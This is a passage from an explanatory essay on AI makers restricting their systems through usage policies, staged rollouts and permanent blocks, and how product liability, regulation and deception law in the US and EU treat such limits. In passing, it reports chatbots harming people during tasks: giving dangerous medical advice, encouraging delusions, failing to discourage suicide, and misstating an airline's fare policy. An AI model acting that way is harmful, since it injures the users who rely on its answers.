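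A reasonable deadline depends on how much risk remains under the restriction. In the earlier example, the usage policy on dosing left 1,010 failures a year and the filter left 140, assuming nobody moved to a rival. Over six weeks, that would mean about 117 failures under the policy and 16 under the filter. Over two years, it would mean 2,020 and 280. Boeing expected its repair to take "six weeks-ish" and it took two years. Google expected a couple of weeks and took six months. Two famous cases aren't a fair sample, but a maker that would accept an interim measure for only six weeks should probably ask what it would do if the repair were still unfinished after six months.

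Some interim measures end quickly. OpenAI's second training pause in 2026 lasted 11 days. But OpenAI had stopped the risky activity altogether, and losing research time every day gave it a strong reason to hurry.

### Loosening a limit in stages

A maker can lift a restriction in stages. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, but only from a short list of products applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

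This is a new service rather than a response to a known fault, but a company could restore a suspended feature in the same stages. A physician who must approve a prescription can stop a bad one before the patient gets it, while one who reads it later can only correct it, and may be too late. With a weekly sample, most mistakes will reach patients without any physician seeing them.

The early stages include so few patients that they can easily miss uncommon mistakes. If the AI made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in the first 500 would be 61%. This may be acceptable for acne creams, since most of the likely harms are mild and reversible, but the same stages would be far too short for a chatbot that helps people come off epilepsy drugs.

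Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, has longer stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The longer stages make sense because the drugs include treatments for diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. Still, in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

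Loosening a restriction in stages controls risk only if a bad result in one stage can block the next. If a service only has to reach its 100th patient to move on, one with many errors would advance as quickly as one with few.

The state's contract with Nolla includes several of the conditions in the table. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company's legal exemption to the service it proposed and requires written approval from all parties for any change to the proposal. The company must monitor the risks. It also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output, which removes one of the usual reasons for adopting a written limit. The exemption ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it, so the people who want the service to continue have to show that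 it should.

### When a limit can be permanent

Some restrictions cover uses that no repair could make acceptable. Undressing people in images without their consent is harmful in itself, however the image tool is retrained. A permanent block on this use would deprive the public of almost nothing of value, and a deadline for lifting it would be pointless.

The "gorilla" block is a harder case. It prevents a deeply insulting error, and the harmless use it also prevents is not very valuable, so Google could defend keeping it permanently. The objection is that a company with a permanent block has little reason to find out why its software confused people with animals, and the same weakness may affect features where no one has thought to block a word. Blocking one label would not protect a Black user whom the software fails to recognise in some other way.

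A limit may also stay in place because a redesign isn't worth the cost. In 2025 the FAA responded to jammed elevators (the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose) on DC-9 and MD-80 jets by adding a check to the flight manual. Manufacturers stopped building these aircraft decades ago and few still carry passengers, so a redesign might never recover its cost. The check is also much easier for pilots than the 737 MAX procedure was. They can calmly confirm that the surfaces move, in the same way on every flight, whereas MAX crews had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in seconds.

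One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the maker would keep the limit if a perfect repair were free. It would for the undressing tool, so that limit needs enforcement but no end date. It probably wouldn't for gorillas and old jets, which means those limits depend on the present cost or quality of repairs. Repairs for AI models are changing quickly, so a limit that was reasonable in 2015 or 2023 may not be reasonable now. The maker should retest the unrestricted system at fixed intervals, perhaps with every major new model, and publish the result even if it decides to keep the block.

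## Does a narrower scope reduce legal responsibility?

A maker has more reason to leave a written limit in place if the limit also protects the maker in court. In the worked example, the usage policy prevented 80 failures, but another 920 still occurred in conversations it forbade. If a breach of the policy were a complete defence, the maker would escape responsibility for all 920. Neither US nor EU law normally treats a breach as a complete defence, but a stated limit can still matter a good deal, depending on the legal question.

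| Legal question | How a narrower scope can help the maker | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation: does the maker owe money to an injured person? | It may count as an adequate warning or move part of the blame to the user | The misuse was foreseeable and a safer design was available |
| Regulatory duties: which rules does the maker have to follow? | It may keep the product out of a regulated class | Advertising or design that points to the excluded use |
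| Deception: did the maker mislead its customers? | It gives customers a more accurate idea of the product | Prominent claims that contradict the limit |

Whether a regulation covers an AI system and whether its maker is liable for harm are separate questions. A chatbot might fall outside medical device law because its maker never promoted it for dosing, but the maker might still owe compensation to a patient injured by its advice.

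### Defective design and missing warnings

In the US, an injured person usually sues under state law. A negligence claim requires proof that the maker was careless. A *strict product liability* claim doesn't, but the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

A product has a *design defect* if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design and the product isn't reasonably safe without that design. In the dosing case, a plaintiff could point to the filter or the retrained model as the alternative. California also lets plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* make this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article. *Failure to warn* is a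 separate claim that better instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk.

A new warning can therefore defeat the second claim without defeating the first. If the chatbot's screen had displayed a warning in large letters never to rely on its tapering schedules, patients would struggle to argue that nobody had warned them. They could still argue that a reasonable company would have stopped the chatbot from writing the schedules.

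Makers can also blame the user, but product law generally expects them to plan for foreseeable misuse. For example, a chair that collapses when someone stands on it may be defective, even though chairs are made for sitting, because people often stand on them. California's standard jury instruction on this defence requires the maker to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A usage policy that forbids a particular use makes this harder to prove, because it suggests that the company foresaw that use.

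It is also somewhat unclear whether a chatbot is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims against Character.AI go ahead, treating its app as a product for those claims. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

### From heeded warnings to safer designs

Courts once gave warnings more weight. The American Law Institute's summaries of US law, called Restatements, don't bind courts but often persuade them. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965, set out strict liability for defective products. Comment j to that section allowed a seller who gave a warning to assume that people would read and heed it. If following the warning made the product safe to use, the product was not defective.

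Under comment j, a written limit alone could give a maker almost all the legal protection it wanted. With a policy against dosing questions, the chatbot would count as safe "if followed", and patients would be responsible for the 92% of dosing conversations that continued.

The Institute reversed this approach in its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under comment l to section 2, a warning doesn't replace a reasonably safe design. If the maker can reasonably design out a risk, it should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment gives the example of a worker who loses his balance on a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. The truck carried a clear warning to keep hands and feet away, but the worker can still argue that it needed a guard, because no warning prevents a person from slipping.

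That same year the Texas Supreme Court took the newer view in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic had mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a warning against this on the tyre's label, and the tyre exploded. The manufacturer relied on comment j. The court upheld the finding of a design defect because there was evidence that a different construction would have prevented the explosion.

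Some states still give weight to comment j, so the same disclaimer may reduce liability more in one court than in another. Comment l also allows for warnings when no safer design is reasonably possible. An AI case may therefore depend largely on what engineers could have done at the time. Comparisons between systems are useful evidence of this. In the Reuters test, for example, three rival systems refused the requests that Grok often granted.

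Terms of service can also include a waiver of the user's right to sue. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, such waivers don't bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury. They work better against claims for purely financial losses, particularly between businesses. They also bind only people who agreed to them, so a pedestrian hit by a patient who has a seizure at the wheel has not given up the right to sue.

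A maker that narrows an AI system's scope after an accident may worry that the change will be treated as an admission of fault. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use later safety measures, including new warnings, to prove an earlier defect. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its supreme court held in 1974 that the rule doesn't cover strict liability. The federal rule makes it safer to issue a warning quickly, but it protects repairs equally, so it gives the maker no reason to choose a warning over a repair.

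### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including strict liability and negligence claims for both design defect and failure to warn.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that Raine had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used the chatbot.

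In its answer, OpenAI attributed the harm to, among other things, "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to PC Gamer. OpenAI also cited its terms of use, noting that users must comply with its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement reported by Carrier Management (2025), he said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

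In fairness to OpenAI, defendants usually list every possible defence in an answer because they may lose the right to raise any they leave out. The causation argument doesn't depend on the terms, so a jury could accept it while giving the policy no weight. But "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with a policy that names suicide and with more than 100 referrals to help, which suggest that the system had often detected the danger. OpenAI's better argument is probably that it foresaw the danger and took reasonable steps against it. That would make the case about the quality of the safeguards, which design-defect law is meant to examine.

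No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence by early December 2026. In February, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The plaintiffs' theories include suicide, the reinforcement of delusions and a general decline in users' mental health (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). More families have sued since, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports that the dispute was still under way on December 1.

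Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge found that a similar case pending in state court was not enough reason to pause the federal suit. This procedural ruling lets the plaintiffs continue but doesn't make OpenAI liable.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This argument is different from breach of terms and perhaps stronger. A company may foresee that somebody will use its chatbot to plan violence but be unable to tell which user will. Whether that excuses OpenAI should depend on what the gunman typed and what its software could have detected.

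### The Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* was a jury case about a car function used outside its stated limits. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe on a two-lane county road, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

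Tesla argued that Autopilot was never a substitute for the driver's judgment and attention, and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

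Tesla owed two thirds less compensation because McGee was inattentive, but Tesla's warnings don't explain the whole reduction, because a driver who looks for a phone at 62 mph is negligent whatever the manual says. The punitive damages suggest that the warnings gave Tesla limited protection. Such damages punish a company's own conduct, and here they were almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

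The verdict is a finding, unlike the claims in *Raine*, but it isn't final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Business groups also want the verdict reversed, as the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* shows. The verdict may also be unusual. Shortly before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted that Tesla had not faced a significant finding of liability in a litigated Autopilot case, despite more than a dozen deaths.

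Benavides and Angulo were standing beside the parked car. Like the pedestrian in the dosing example, they could not comply with a limit meant for the driver.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried to disclaim all responsibility for its chatbot before a Canadian tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could claim the discount within 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. Air Canada didn't grant the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to another page on the website that said so.

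In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this "remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

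The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind other courts, and Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not a defective product. Still, the decision is a bad sign for anyone who publishes a chatbot to answer questions and relies on a linked page to correct its answers, as New York City did with its business chatbot. A prominent warning might have changed the tribunal's decision, but Air Canada doesn't seem to have shown Moffatt one.

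### The EU's new product liability rules

EU law is about to become less favourable to makers that rely on disclaimers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so a company may face different rules for successive versions of its software.

The new directive expressly includes software, even if the customer only uses it over the internet. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to some property and data. A claimant doesn't have to prove negligence. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

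Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, so a stated limit is relevant, but they must also consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's introductory text, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse caused by lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. The text adds that warnings can't by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe, so a maker can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

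Article 15 prevents the maker from limiting or excluding its liability to the injured person by contract. A clause disclaiming liability for all harm from medical answers would have no effect on a claim under the directive, even if the patient had clicked "I agree". The patient's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the compensation. A court could find fault if the patient understood a specific warning and ignored it, but that is much harder to show when the warning was a sentence deep in the terms of service.

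A maker can normally escape liability if a defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that remained under its control. The operator of a hosted chatbot controls the model throughout, so it can't disclaim responsibility for a fault discovered after launch.

Chatbot makers have one promising argument, which is that the directive does not count information as a product. In *Krone*, a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. OpenAI or another maker could argue that a bad dosing schedule likewise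 does not make its chatbot defective. The obvious reply is that producing the answer is the software's function, while a newspaper only carries what somebody else wrote. The Court has not decided whether the reasoning in *Krone* applies to chatbots.

### How US regulators infer intended use

A stated limit can help a maker more in determining which regulations apply. In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, subject to some exceptions. But the FDA doesn't have to accept the maker's label as conclusive evidence of intent.

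The FDA's regulation defines a product's intended use by the maker's *objective intent*, which the agency can infer from the label, advertising, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. If a chatbot's terms rule out medical advice but its advertisements show a patient using it to adjust her medication, the FDA may give the advertisements more weight.

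Regulators can also infer a product's intended use from its design alone. In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. WHOOP had presented the feature as a wellness tool, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Six months later the agency relaxed its guidance, and it now allows some wellness products to report blood pressure without its review, so a product's regulatory status can change even when the product and its disclaimer stay the same.

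It is harder to say whether a company is responsible for an excluded use that it knows about. A 2021 amendment prevents the FDA from inferring a new intended use solely because a company knows that health professionals use its authorised device for that purpose. This protects device makers from responsibility for every off-label decision by a doctor. But it doesn't clearly protect the maker of an unauthorised chatbot that patients use at home, particularly if the maker has studied their dosing questions and improved the answers.

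The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's social media posts presented ChatGPT as a way to manage one's healthcare, and that other advertisements showed it making self-care plans. The state is suing over deception and public nuisance, not device regulation, and hasn't proved its case. But if a regulator wanted to know what ChatGPT was for, posts like these would be relevant alongside a usage policy.

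### Intended purpose under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the maker's own statements a larger role. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider (usually the maker) specifies in its instructions, promotional and sales materials, and technical documents. For many systems, that purpose determines whether they are *high-risk*, a class that includes software for ranking job applicants or judging creditworthiness. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

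Suppose a company offers a general-purpose chatbot and excludes recruitment in its terms, but an employer uses it to rank applicants anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The employer would then need to manage the system's risks, prepare its technical documentation and have it assessed for compliance before use. The original company would no longer be the provider of that system.

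Normally, the original company must still cooperate with the employer and supply the information it needs. But Article 25 removes that duty if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms can therefore move the legal work to the employer and excuse the company from helping with it.

Excluding recruitment in the terms probably isn't enough if everything else the company says about the product contradicts the exclusion. The definition of intended purpose includes sales material, so a company that advertises its chatbot to recruiters has made recruitment part of that purpose. The terms matter most when a company sells a general tool and doesn't mention recruitment in its marketing. A clear and consistent exclusion should then usually keep the company out of the high-risk rules, even if some employers ignore it.

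The European Commission's guidelines partly support this reading. Under its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer can clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a system for that market, that company takes over the model provider's duties. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines cover practices that the Act bans outright, such as harmful manipulation. Under these guidelines, providers are expected to exclude such uses in their terms and also build in effective safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. Neither document specifies when an exclusion keeps a general chatbot out of the high-risk class, and only the Court of Justice can settle that definitively.

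The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that successfully excludes every high-risk purpose isn't such a provider, so this rule doesn't require it to consider whether users will ignore the exclusion. The most capable general-purpose models are a partial exception, because their developers have to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks whatever the terms exclude.

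If a provider finds that a system already classed as high-risk breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

Narrowing the purpose isn't on this list, but a provider could argue that it brings the system into conformity. Suppose a recruitment tool gives unfairly low scores to people who have taken career breaks, and its maker adds an instruction not to use it for those applicants. Employers would have to read every CV to know whom to exclude, which is the work they bought the tool to avoid. It is plainly foreseeable that they would use it on these applicants anyway, and Article 9(5) puts design changes ahead of information, so the instruction alone would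 be hard to defend.

The Act also gives a narrower purpose more force than an ordinary usage policy has. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to take measures to follow the provider's instructions, and authorities can fine those that don't. This may improve compliance among banks, hospitals and large employers. The requirement doesn't affect a patient's use at home, because the Act's duties for users don't cover personal, non-professional use.

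### Safety claims and deception

A company can also break the law by misleading people about what its product does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. State laws vary but are often similar. Under the FTC's advertising guidance, a company can use a disclosure to qualify a claim, but a disclosure that contradicts the claim doesn't stop the ad from being deceptive.

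On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states say that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage violence and suicide, and that some of its safeguards are easy to get around.

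One of the statements the states challenge is a declared limit, OpenAI's rating of its app as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and above. They count it among the measures that created a false appearance of safety. An age rating excludes younger children, but it also implies that the product is suitable for everyone else. If it isn't, narrowing the scope to teenagers and adults can mislead the parents of teenagers.

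The states also say the harms were foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The allegations may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, reported in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until the company can offer a safe version for teenagers.

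Florida had already sued in June. Texas sued later in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). At least 11 states have now sued. These are all allegations, and no court has yet found that OpenAI deceived anyone.

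Florida's case shows how a usage policy can become a problem for the company that wrote it. The state alleges that OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information. It also cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". For more than a year, OpenAI's policy barred tailored medical advice without a licensed professional. A court might conclude that the advertisements gave people a different idea of the product from the one OpenAI's lawyers described.

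OpenAI can reasonably reply that an advertisement doesn't have to list every flaw, that most adults know chatbots make mistakes, and that ChatGPT carries a notice saying so. It can also reply that encouraging people to ask about their health is different from telling them to manage without a doctor. Much will depend on what ordinary users understood. In 2023 the FTC demanded OpenAI's research on that question, along with its statements about the limits and risks of its products, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

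In September 2025 the FTC opened a wider inquiry and ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they tell users and parents about intended audiences and possible harms. It also asked how they monitor and enforce compliance with their own terms. The answers could show whether the companies know their compliance rates. The inquiry was a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. A year later, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation. Neither the study nor the investigation has produced public findings.

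Even a successful deception case might not make a product safer. A company can correct a misleading claim by improving the product or by claiming less. OpenAI might satisfy a court by removing every reference to health from its advertising and putting a blunt warning on each screen, even if ChatGPT kept giving the same answers. Prosecutors can also ask for changes to the product. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

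### When the user should carry more of the responsibility

There is a good argument for letting a stated limit shift some responsibility to the customer that deploys the system. The customer often knows the setting better than the maker and can control what happens there. If the maker has to pay whenever a customer ignores a clear limit, it may refuse to supply useful tools or raise the price for careful customers, and customers have less reason to train their staff. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, and sometimes that is the customer.

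Whisper in hospitals is a plausible example. OpenAI had little control over Nabla's decisions to build the model into a medical product and delete the recordings. Making Nabla responsible would put the cost of the harm on the company that could test the software on medical speech and prevent the harm.

US law already lets suppliers shift some responsibility to buyers in some cases. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier of a dangerous material can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn the people who will come into contact with it. The supplier has to show both that the buyer was warned or already knew of the danger, and that relying on the buyer was reasonable. A maker that knows its customers routinely ignore a limit would have trouble showing that its reliance was reasonable.

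For AI systems, the argument holds when the deployer knows about the specific fault, can recognise when it matters and has a practical way to prevent the harm. The hospital with the cancer software, for example, could act on the maker's warning because the warning named the scanner settings that caused the problem. A warning that results may vary would have been useless. The deployer must also be able to pay for the harm, because moving responsibility to a company with no money or insurance leaves the injured person without compensation.

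Legal responsibility can lead a deployer to change its behaviour. Detroit's police, for example, adopted more specific face-recognition rules when the city settled with Robert Williams. The police were in a better position to make that change than the software company because they run the line-ups.

The argument is much weaker for a patient asking a chatbot how to stop taking an epilepsy drug. The patient can't test the model and is asking because they usually can't tell a safe schedule from a dangerous one. The maker can review thousands of such answers and change how the model responds to all later patients.
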